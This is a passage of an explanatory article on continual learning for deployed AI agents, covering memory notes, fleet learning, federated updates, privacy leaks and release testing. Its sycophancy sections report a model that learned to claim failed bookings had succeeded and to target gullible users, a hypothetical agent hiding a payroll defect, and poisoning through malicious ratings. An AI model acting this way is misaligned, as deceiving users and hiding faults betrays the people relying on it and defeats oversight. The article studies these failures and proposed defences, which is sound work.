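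Their algorithm scores a note by the rewards on the tasks that follow it. If the next three tasks earn 1, 0 and 1, the note's return is about 0.67, apart from a small reward for correct formatting. The algorithm compares this return with those of notes at the same position in other runs of the sequence. An attempt at a task also gets credit for later successes, so exploring can be worthwhile even if it hurts performance on the current task.

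One type of environment is a grid with holes, where buttons A to D move the player in four directions. Which button moves the player in which direction varies between environments but stays fixed within each. Training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 18% to 45% on the first task of a sequence and from 28% to 76% on the fourth, so the benefit of earlier experience grew from 10 percentage points to 31. Better play alone can't explain this growth, because the player can't know in advance what each button does.

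With similar training, a 27-billion-parameter model roughly matched the much stronger Qwen3.8-Max in three simulated science and engineering environments. In one of them, the untrained model had done worse with its own notes than without them. All of this training used simulations and repeated runs of the same sequence, so it still needs rollouts, but it could make a model better at learning from work that nobody can repeat. The evidence that this ability carries over is weaker. In a simulated computer terminal, the trained model improved but did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones, probably because the tasks had little in common.

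### Whether notes can pass on a skill

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that notes and long contexts can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. It says notes can give a model the right information, such as a company's procedures, while gains in intelligence can wait for the next model. Amodei reaches much the same conclusion in his case for learning in context.

The best-known objection to written notes is Patel's example of saxophone students who each read the notes left by earlier students and still can't play. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives a possible reason: learning in context probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changing the weights could create new ones. It describes an experiment with Hope, a design in which some weights keep changing during use. A model had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other.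 With ordinary in-context learning, it lost the first language when it started on the second, but a version with several layers of changing weights retained almost all of the first.

The results with notes mostly concern knowledge that fits into words, such as which menu contains the customer reviews or how a database stores prices. They support the first side for jobs like the Danish release. The nearest test of a physical skill is *EvoTER* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), in which robots improved their written procedures for using tools while the model's weights stayed fixed. Success on long real-world tasks rose from 20% to between 80% and 100%. Notes can therefore improve physical work, but the robots were learning how to combine and use their tools, which is closer to learning a new piece on the saxophone than to learning to play the instrument.

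Other evidence favours Patel. WebRL's win on the 70-billion-parameter model suggests that weights can hold something useful that the retrieved records missed. Li and colleagues also accept that their method is poorly suited to chess positions and time series, because text doesn't capture which cases are alike. In the tests by Asawa and colleagues, even the best system learned little about poker opponents or disease outbreaks. The tests didn't include any method that changes the weights, so it is unclear whether one would have done better.

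A note is clearly the best place for the Danish company's rule and the reason for it. Recognising from a graph that the payment system is starting to fail may take practice, like playing the saxophone, and an agent might need hundreds of examples to learn it. One company will rarely have that many, so the skills that most need weight updates may also be the hardest to train from a single customer's work.

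The table compares the options for a lesson of this kind.

| Place | Capacity | Speed of learning | Legibility | Reversibility | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | Very large | Slow; usually needs many examples | Very low | Restore an old checkpoint, which also removes later lessons | Severe without precautions; less with replay or RL |
| Adapter | Limited by its size | Faster to train, but still needs examples | Very low | Switch it off | Can be severe while it is on; the base model is safe |
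| Sparse memory slots | Large | Fast for single facts in small models | Low; the changed slots are known, but not readable | Restore the old slot values, if later lessons haven't changed them | Small in tests so far |
| Written notes | Large on disk, small in context | Available for the next task | High | Edit or delete the note | None in the weights, but notes can go stale or unread |
| Stored attempts, as in JitRL | Grows with storage | Available for the next attempt | Fairly high; each record is readable | Delete the records | None in the weights, but retrieval can pick misleading cases |
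| Full history in context | Limited by the context window | Immediate | High, but long | Remove it from the context | None in the weights; old material drops out when space runs short |

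## Pooling experience across many copies

An agent that spends a week on each task would need 19 years to finish a thousand of them, but a thousand copies can finish that many every week. A developer still gets at most 52 rounds of improvement a year, but each round can draw on far more evidence. If an agent succeeds about half the time, a year of its own results gives an estimate of its success rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A week of results from a thousand copies reduces that error to 1.6 points. Patel and Sutskever also discussed copies that learn different jobs and then merge what they have learned, which people can't do.

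Pooling experience only helps if the copies learn things that other copies can use, and if the developer has a way to combine what they learn. If a thousand copies all use the same method, the developer learns nothing about the alternatives.

### General skill and local customs

Suppose 10,000 customers each provide 50 usable episodes a week. The developer can use all 500,000 to teach a general skill, such as finding the cause of a failed test, but has only 50 a week for teaching the customs of one company, such as how long its managers like progress reports to be.

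Shrinkage is a standard statistical method for combining a small local sample with a large pooled one:

estimate = n/(n + k) × local average + k/(n + k) × pooled average,

where n is the number of local episodes and k sets how many of them it takes to match the influence of the pool. With k = 200, 50 local episodes count for 50/250, or 20%. If managers accept short reports 50% of the time across all customers and 70% of the time at this company, the estimate for the company is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50% = 54%. Local evidence would count for half after four weeks and for 93% after a year, provided the company's customs stay the same. At a company that completes one month-long project a month, it would still count for only 6% after a year.

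The right k is the variance of single outcomes at one customer divided by the variance of the true averages across customers, so it is smaller when customers differ more. A pass-or-fail outcome with a 50% success rate has a variance of 0.25, so k = 200 is right when customers' true averages typically differ from the overall average by about 3.5 percentage points. If they typically differ by 10 points, k should be 25, and the same 50 episodes get two-thirds of the weight. A developer therefore needs a different k for each kind of lesson. When a manager explains a custom, one episode is enough.

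### Ways to combine what copies learn

The simplest design is a central update, in which the developer collects every agent's trajectories, trains a single model on all of them, and sends the new weights to everyone. Dong and colleagues use this arrangement for their text games. They ran repeated rounds on Frozen Lake, with each improved model collecting the records for the next. The model solved more levels, and by the third round its answers were about 30% shorter. Everything the agent saw leaves the customer's machine, possibly including source code and emails. If the agent already runs on the developer's servers, the developer already has that material, and the remaining question is whether it may keep the material and train on it.

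A developer can also combine a shared model with a separate adapter for each customer, trained on that customer's experience. If the customer trains the adapter on its own machines, none of that experience has to leave them. But the customer then needs a copy of the base model, which companies with closed models rarely provide. Otherwise, the customer sends its trajectories to the developer, who uses them only for that customer's adapter. Frequent updates to the shared model are awkward because each one may require retraining 10,000 adapters.

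Federated averaging, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, moves the training to the customers. Each one starts from the same weights and trains on its own episodes. A server then combines the results:

w = Σᵢ (nᵢ / n) wᵢ,

where wᵢ stands for customer i's weights after training, nᵢ for its number of episodes, and n for the total. Suppose three companies with 50, 30 and 20 episodes move a weight from 1.0 to 1.4, 1.1 and 0.6. The new shared value is 0.5 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1.15. The largest company has the most influence, and the third gets a change in the opposite direction from the one its own work called for.

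The trained weights and the episode count leave the customer's machine, but the trajectories stay. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, every customer would have to upload 200 gigabytes per round, so averaging adapters is more practical. An adapter's effect is the product of its two matrices, B and A, so the server has to average the products rather than the separate matrices. If each matrix is a single number, one customer might end up with B = 1 and A = 1, and another with B = −1 and A = −1. Both adapters change the model by +1, but averaging the matrices separately gives B = 0 and A = 0, which changes nothing.

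Copies of a model can pool written lessons in a shared memory store without changing the model's weights. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ShareMem, a store that shares procedures across users but keeps preferences with each user. A language model first adds a lesson to the user's own notes, replacing personal details with advice on which preferences to look up. Only accepted changes go on to the shared store, so ideally only the rewritten procedure leaves the user's notes. Before a new task, the agent receives up to five relevant procedures from the user's notes and the shared store.

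On recorded websites, agents with ShareMem chose the right next step 2.4–4.1 percentage points more often than agents with only their own user's notes, which did not cover the website in question. When Hu and colleagues redistributed the same material so that about half the tasks had relevant local notes, the gain for one model fell from 4.1 points to 1.3. It disappeared when 99% of tasks had them. Pooling notes therefore helps most with work that is new to one customer but familiar to others.

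The quality of the experience matters just as much. Those notes came from human demonstrations, and when Hu and colleagues instead used agents' own attempts, including mistakes, the advantage of sharing shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. Deployment mostly supplies agents' own attempts, so a shared store needs a good filter. In a test where agents started without notes, sharing added 0.7 points when attempts needed at least half their steps correct to enter the store, and 2.8 points when they needed 90%.

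### AgiBot's robot fleet

AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, has tested the central design on physical work. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model on the combined experience of 16 two-armed robots doing eight tasks. Four robots handled four kinds of grocery restocking. The other 12 were split evenly among four longer tasks: brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes. These usually take three to five minutes each.

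The model first trained on 652 hours of stored data, about a third of it failures. The robots then worked for four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of new experience, and people took over when a robot needed correction. A central program trained the model on roughly equal amounts of old and new data and regularly sent updated weights to the whole fleet. In an eight-hour run, data from a finished attempt typically reached the program in 41 seconds, and a new model reached the robots in 38 seconds.

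A robot earned a reward of 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 at all other times. AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the company's own summary, notes that a failure late in brewing tea may result from a poor grasp much earlier. To pass the outcome back to such moments, the system estimates the value Q of each one-second block of actions from the situation that follows it:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ³⁰ V_τ(s′).

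Here s is the situation, a is the block of 30 small actions, r is the reward during that second, and s′ is the situation afterwards. V_τ(s′) estimates how well things can go from there, and γ, set at 0.9999, slightly discounts later rewards, so a success four minutes away has a value of 0.49. A success raises the value of the last block, then of the block before it, and so on back to the start. For the longer tasks, the first stage of training looked ten seconds ahead instead of one, so the value of a success reached the start of a four-minute attempt in about 24 steps instead of 240.

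For V_τ, the system predicts a distribution of values because the stored data mix good and bad choices in similar situations. Suppose 80% of the recorded choices in some situation have a value of 0.2 and the other 20% have a value of 0.9. The average is 0.34, but a robot that chooses well can expect 0.9. Wang and colleagues therefore use a high percentile, about the 90th during live training, and lower it when the predicted values are widely spread. Each update needs only one block and what followed it, so this method also avoids the product of importance weights that makes long off-policy trajectories hard to use. But an error in one value estimate can spread to the estimates for earlier steps.

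| Training method | Four grocery tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| RECAP, reinforcement learning in separate offline rounds | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| HG-DAgger, imitation with human corrections | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| AgiBot's method, before live work | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| AgiBot's method, after live work | 0.99 | 0.91 |

AgiBot's method averaged 0.95 over all eight tasks, while RECAP and HG-DAgger each averaged 0.85. When Wang and colleagues replaced the distribution of values with a single number, the score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78. Each step of a long task earns credit, or half credit if it needed a second try, so 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of attempts succeeded completely.

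Wang and colleagues didn't vary the number of robots, so their results don't show how much the pooling contributed. A later study, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), compared fleets of different sizes, up to 96 AgiBot robots. Its method uses failures to find similar moments in successful attempts, then trains more heavily on what the successful robots did there. On packing a phone and its accessories into a box, the starting model succeeded 79.2% of the time. Training on data from eight robots made it worse, perhaps because they had too few successes to cover the different ways of failing. Success rose to 86.7% with data from 16 robots and 98.3% with data from 96, measured on two robots that had supplied no training data. Each robot worked for the same length of time, so the larger fleets had more data as well as more variety.

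The robots in each experiment shared a few well-defined tasks, and in the larger study an operator labelled every attempt as a success or a failure. Software agents often lack these advantages.

### Private data and conflicting lessons

Every copy receives everything in a shared update, including any shift in the model's values and any private information. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent saves one scientist's preferred settings for crystallography experiments. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary may reveal an unpublished project.

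Simple checks can stop a store from returning one user's private records to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which separating the records, filtering them by owner, or checking ownership before the agent sees them each blocked this leak. These checks don't help when a lesson meant for everyone contains a secret. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) therefore calls for consent before sharing and a way for users to inspect and delete what a system has learned from them. *GateMem* (2026) tested current agents on usefulness, access control and deletion together and judged them far from ready for shared use in institutions.

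Private data are harder to remove from a model's weights than from a separate record, which can be deleted. The model can memorise a passage from one customer and repeat it to another. A developer can add random noise and limit how much each customer's data change the weights, but this also weakens lessons that only one customer could have taught.

A lesson saved from one user can cause errors for another, even when it reveals nothing about the first. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that answers questions about hospital databases. One user asked about "last year", meaning the past 12 months. The agent saved that definition and later applied it for someone who meant the calendar year. Across three datasets, harmless conventions like this changed another user's result in 57–71% of test runs. The study deliberately paired requests likely to clash, so the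 rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

Yang and colleagues then had a language model remove personal conventions before anything entered the shared store. This reduced the rate from 57% to 6% when agents shared a chat history, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital databases, where the agent also saved code. Labels aren't a complete remedy either. Hu and colleagues showed agents other users' preferences, labeled by owner, and told the agents not to copy these. Agents still misused them in about 3.4% of the failed tasks where they had seen such preferences, and one model did so in 10.7% of its failed coding tasks.

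### False feedback

A single user can also mislead a shared model deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) simulated a user who could only write prompts and rate the answers. After training on 100 malicious ratings mixed with 10,000 honest ones, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a false financial claim in 73% of two-option questions, up from 34%. Its general test scores hardly changed, so a standard benchmark would probably have missed the problem.

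The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that honest ratings on other subjects do little to counteract them. If so, adding customers doesn't make a pool safe. The effect was weaker in open-ended answers, where false facts seldom appeared, but an insecure coding habit showed up in 60% of the model's programs. The models were small, and commercial systems may have safeguards that the study couldn't test.

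Hillel and colleagues call for better auditing but don't test a defence. An obvious defence is to limit each account's influence. With a cap of five ratings per account, 100 false ratings would take 20 accounts. For shared notes, the developer can check where each one came from. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), this reduced the success of poisoned notes passed between agents from over 60% to about 3%. Rejecting unusual data is less reliable because, as *Hail to the Thief* (2025) points out, a model early in training needs its few unusual, high-reward attempts in order to improve. The paper proposes checking how likely the model was to produce each attempt, or having another model look for malicious content.

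Developers can also learn how much to trust each person who gives feedback. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) trains a reward model together with a trust weight for each person. The weight rises if the person's judgments agree with the shared reward, approaches zero if they look random, and turns negative if they consistently disagree with it, so the system reverses them. This can recover useful information from an attacker. But a company that wants the opposite of what other customers want would look the same as an attacker, and the system could learn to do the reverse of what the company asks.

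## When the model learns to please users instead of serving them

Honest users can also mislead a model by approving of the wrong things. When the reward is a user's reaction, an agent can earn more reward by doing better work or by influencing the user. The training algorithm receives only the reaction, so it reinforces both.

Suppose an agent spends six weeks replacing a company's payroll system. The manager will check the first month's payslips, which are correct, before deciding whether to approve the project. But the new system mishandles people who changed jobs during the year, and nobody will notice until it produces the annual tax statements eight months later. The agent's tests found signs of the problem. It can spend three more days on a repair, which the manager can't see and which makes the project late. It can mention the problem in its final report, which lowers the chance of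 approval from 90% to 70%. Or it can say nothing and keep the chance at 90%. Saying nothing has the highest expected reward, so training will favour it even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how strong this effect is. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is agreeing with people when they are wrong.) If training maximises a reward r while limiting the KL divergence from the original model, the best possible policy is

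π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) e^(βr(x, y)) / Z,

where x is the prompt, y is the response, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how hard training pushes for reward. Suppose the original model leaves out such warnings 10% of the time. With β at 10, the 0.2 difference in expected reward multiplies the odds of an omission by e², or 7.4, and omissions rise to 45%. With β at 20 they rise to 86%.

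For any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, the change in its probability is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the original probability, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among responses that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the average among the rest. If the original model never leaves out a warning, p is 0 and training has nothing to amplify. When β is large, a few responses that delight users can outweigh many that slightly annoy them.

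### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness and safety, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say how much each change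 contributed, so the episode is only suggestive evidence against training on thumbs ratings.

The test results before release were mostly good. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to get good ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released it.

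The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block launches over behavioural problems even when the A/B results were good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight.

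### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Several months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had produced much worse behaviour in simulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. After each round of conversations, training made highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

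In one setting, a user asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead. In another setting, users wanted support for violence, theft or drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. It behaved almost entirely well at first, but the harmful responses appeared within a few rounds.

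The model also learned which users to mislead. Williams and colleagues set up the simulation so that only 2% of therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. Giving it to everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, so the model could earn the most reward by recognising the 2% from clues in their background and treating everyone else properly. It did this even when the background didn't describe those users as gullible. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored about the same as before training.

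Two remedies worked only in part. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, they hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but they sometimes improved the test scores, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task the trained model went from lying about bookings to discouraging the user in subtler ways, such as remarking on the weather in New York.

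Williams and colleagues designed the users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training does if such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse.

### What real ratings favour

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for the same incentive in more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They flagged those that risked distorting a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting every message to a partner. Flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was also above average when people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when they had acted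 against their own values, often with signs of regret, so users seem to have rated conversations lower when they noticed the harm.

These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. A reward model can also weaken the incentive. Sharma and colleagues took prompts that invited bad advice and used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 responses. The share of disempowering responses changed little.

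*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak general preference for agreement. In Chatbot Arena, where people compare two answers, they preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. Often the user was right and agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral claims, the gap grew from 8.6 to 23.4 percentage points. In another dataset, which sampled people from five countries to capture diverse values, the gap for such claims was −2.3 points, meaning people preferred the less agreeable answer slightly more often. A model's incentive to agree with users therefore depends a good deal on who gives the feedback and what they are asked to judge.

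An agent can also become more sycophantic without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A memory store that holds such profiles could have the same effect.

### Whether real users are harder to fool

Composer's two reward hacks showed that the reward can miss what users want, although Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue that real users are "less forgiving" than a benchmark. Even a perfect record of users' reactions reflects only what they know at the time.

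*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested how much this matters by training two shopping assistants on ratings from a language model. One assistant's ratings were given right after the conversation, and the other's once the outcome was known. Then 200 people each used one of the assistants to shop for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They rated the assistant twice, before and after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

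| Result with real shoppers | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People rated the two assistants almost equally before the outcome, although one led them to much worse decisions. Afterwards, they were as harsh as Jackson and colleagues expect.

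Kongsilp's simulated customers show that how well users' reactions indicate success can vary within one kind of job. The customers sometimes sincerely thanked an agent for work it hadn't done. On shop orders, the judge detected approval after 50% of completed tasks and only 6% of failed ones, so reactions were a useful guide. On airline bookings, it detected approval more often after failures than after completed tasks.

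Users also sometimes fail to notice that a model has served them badly even when they can see the result. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students debugged two machine-learning models, one with a chatbot that agreed with their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. The students could check their model's accuracy at any time. They did worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet 71% noticed no difference between the two, and the students rated both as equally helpful and reliable. As novices, they probably didn't know how much better the result could have been. Familiarity with AI may not help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people who use AI often are as likely as other people to be deceived by it.

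A programmer reviewing a small edit can usually see and judge the result, so Cursor's argument is reasonable for most of Composer's early work. The argument is weaker for the payroll project, because the manager approves it before the full outcome is known.

### Rewards that are harder to influence

The most direct remedy is to ask for the rating later. Liang and colleagues avoid a long wait by having a language model simulate what happens after the decision and showing this to the rater. The simulation doesn't depend on how the assistant described the product, so exaggeration can't improve it. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered the value of users' decisions, while training with simulated outcomes raised both. For the payroll system, a developer could run the year-end process on a copy with invented employees before asking for the manager's approval. That would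 reveal the defect only if some of those employees had changed jobs, and the need to include such employees is harder to foresee than the need to check whether a television has 8K resolution.

Collecting ratings later doesn't help if users don't learn the truth in the meantime. Most of the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation, so a later rating might have been just as favourable. Long-term satisfaction is also a user reaction, so a model can learn to influence it too.

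An independent check can compare the agent's claims with a record the agent can't alter. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, looking up the booking would expose the agent's lie, but not an attempt to talk the user out of the trip. Rewarding only completed bookings would discourage both, but it would also penalise an agent that rightly advised against travelling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training for truthfulness can also backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect.

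Keeping the judge separate from the learner at least prevents training from making the judge more lenient. The first version of Kongsilp's separate judge interpreted 82.6% of a fixed set of reactions correctly at the start and 82.8% two weeks later. Models that learned from it scored 39.7 on average, compared with 16.1 for models that judged themselves using the user's comments, but there were only five of each, so the difference could be due to chance. The learner can still exploit a fixed judge's weaknesses, and the judge's instructions can introduce more. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges instructed to emphasise values such as supportiveness, inappropriate agreement ended about 3 percentage points higher than with judges instructed to play those values down.

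Developers can also limit how hard they optimise for reactions. Han and colleagues tested weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for the reward for hearts in Meta's chatbot. The higher weight produced the 28% rise in hearts but reduced the helpfulness score by 16%. It also raised the share of responses containing "bye" from 0.7% to 2.8%, because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat. With the lower weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%, but "bye" still appeared in 2.0% of responses. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a separate helpfulness score is high.

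Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps agreement from rising above its original rate. In the payroll example, the equivalent would be to subtract 0.2 from the reward of every report that omits the warning. But to apply that penalty, the developer has to find out which reports omit something, which requires already knowing about the defect.

Frequent updates make such a limit harder to enforce. Suppose a developer makes 20 updates with β at 1, each time limiting the distance from the previous version. The exponents add up, so the result is the same as one update with β at 20. Omitted warnings rise from 10% to 86%, although no single update adds more than about 5 percentage points. Measuring the distance from a fixed earlier version would prevent this, but it would also restrict how much the agent could learn from its work.

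## Testing, releasing and rolling back learned updates

Small changes add up, so a developer has to check each update before release and also track their combined effect. Suppose an agent moves databases for thousands of customers. The live version always tests its backup by restoring it on a spare machine, which takes 40 minutes. Customers complain less when the job is quick, so the latest round of training produced a candidate that skips the test. If the candidate is released, then in about one migration in 2,000 the customer will need the backup and find that it doesn't work.

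### From session records to general release

The developer starts by filtering the session records. A program can remove passwords, duplicates, sessions the developer has no permission to use, and bursts of ratings from a single account. It won't remove the records that lead to the lesson about backups, because each one comes from an honest customer who was satisfied with a migration that worked.

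Training on the filtered records produces a candidate model. The developer gives it a version number and keeps a list of its training data, which will matter if the update later has to be rolled back. A candidate whose weights have changed much more than usual is already suspect.

The next step is to test capability and safety, using suites like those Cursor runs before each release. These can reveal lost skills and weakened refusals, but small suites can miss modest declines. With 500 tasks and a success rate of about 60%, a comparison of overall scores reliably detects only drops of about 9 percentage points or more. Comparing the two versions task by task lowers this threshold to about 4 points if their results differ on a tenth of the tasks. The suite will expose the missing backup test only if somebody has written a task in which the backup is broken. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models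 stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter article on companies in this field, recommends turning each failure into a regression test, but in this case the test would be added only after a customer had lost data.

The developer can then run the candidate in shadow mode, where it receives copies of live requests while customers get only the live model's work. This reveals crashes, slow responses, malformed tool calls and odd behaviour on requests that test writers didn't anticipate. Shadow mode works less well on long tasks, because once the candidate proposes a different command from the live model, there is no real result to give it unless the developer lets it work in a copy of the customer's system. Replaying old sessions is a similar method that costs less. OpenAI replays recorded work from Codex to measure how an unreleased model tends to behave, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表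 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Counting commands in either kind of run would show that the candidate tests fewer backups, but neither kind would show how customers react or how the omission harms them.

In a canary release, a small share of users, say 1%, gets the candidate, and the developer compares their results with everyone else's. This is the first step that can harm customers. In the example, the results wrongly suggest that the candidate is better, because jobs finish 40 minutes sooner and complaints fall. If the trial covers 1,000 migrations, there is a 61% chance that none of them ends with a useless backup. The developer then widens the release to 10%, 50% and finally all users, while keeping the old checkpoint loaded on some machines. The fault will probably become visible over 20,000 migrations, because about ten customers will have lost data.

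### How much evidence a release needs

Suppose 20.0% of interactions leave the user dissatisfied, and an update would lower this to 19.8%. A standard approximation for the number of interactions needed in each group is

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the rate and d is the difference. It gives the developer an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Here n is 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.002², or 640,000. Interactions from the same user resemble each other, which raises the number further. If each user contributes 20 interactions with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the requirement grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, to about 1.9 million.

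Leaving that correction aside, a product with a million interactions a day would need 31 hours, or about six five-hour cycles, to fill two equal groups. A 1% canary needs only about 320,000 interactions because the comparison group is much larger, but collecting them takes 32 days. In five hours it collects about 2,100, enough to detect a rise in dissatisfaction from 20% to about 22.5%. A one-cycle canary is therefore enough to stop a badly broken update, but not to distinguish a slightly better one from a slightly worse one.

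Rare harms need a different calculation. If a harm occurs with probability q per interaction, the chance of seeing none in n interactions is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/q. To rule out a harm rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 300,000 interactions with no cases. The 1% canary would take a month to collect that many. If monitoring catches only half of such harms, the required number doubles. This threshold isn't especially strict, since a harm at that rate would occur ten times a day in this product.

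Both calculations come out much worse for week-long tasks. If a company had 100,000 agents on week-long projects, a 1% canary would complete 1,000 projects a week and take almost six years to reach 300,000 clean ones. Frequent releases also leave fewer projects to judge each version by. If four versions ship each day and every project stays with the version that started it, 28 versions are in use at once. Each version starts about 3,600 projects, enough to detect a difference of 2.7 percentage points between two versions, but by the time the results arrive a week later, another 28 versions have shipped. The developer could instead switch running projects to the newest version, but then 28 versions would have worked on each project, and its outcome would be weak evidence about any one of them.

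### Losses too small to detect

Suppose an update can cost 0.1% of an agent's success rate without anyone noticing. With four updates a day for 90 days, the share that remains is

0.999³⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70,

so the agent loses about 30%. This is a pessimistic case because it assumes that every update makes things worse, whereas developers select updates that improve some measure. The losses are therefore more likely in qualities that the developer doesn't measure or reward, such as careful backups.

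The remedy is to compare the current model with a fixed reference checkpoint as well as with its immediate predecessor. If the success rate starts at 80% and each update loses 0.1% of it, the drop becomes easier to detect as it grows:

| Updates since the reference | Success rate | Tasks per group needed to detect the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.9% | 4 million |
| 4 (one day) | 79.7% | about 250,000 |
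| 28 (one week) | 77.8% | about 5,500 |
| 120 (30 days) | 70.9% | about 360 |
| 360 (90 days) | 55.8% | about 60 |

Medical statisticians call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software. A new version was acceptable if neither its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) nor its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) was more than 5 points lower, and at least one of them was higher. In one simulation, each version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so ten updates would lower both by 6.25 points, even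 though each update was acceptable under the rule.

Testing each candidate only against the last approved version consistently let this decline through. Requiring candidates to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version controlled it. In another simulation, quality rose at first and then fluctuated. The software could lose most of its gains there and still pass a test against only the original version, and that policy did about as badly as approving everything. Testing against the last approved version did best in that simulation, because the stricter policies used more demanding tests and so were slower to accept improvements.

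Feng and colleagues also limit mistaken approvals over time, because a test with a 5% error rate, applied to 360 useless updates, will approve about 18 of them by luck. Their stricter policies cap the expected number of bad approvals within a window of recent updates, and each test uses up part of that allowance. They test each candidate only on data collected after the developer has proposed it, so nobody can tune it to the test. A company that reuses one test suite lacks this protection. If it trains ten equally good candidates and scores each with a standard error of 2.2 points, the top scorer will appear about 3.4 points better than average by luck.

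These guarantees assume that patients and data stay much the same, so they are at best approximate for an agent whose customers keep changing what they ask for.

### Drift limits

Drift is the accumulated difference in behaviour between the current model and an earlier tested version. When drift reaches a set limit, the developer stops releasing updates until the model passes the full set of tests again. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) proposes such limits, along with detailed logs of what a model has learned since release.

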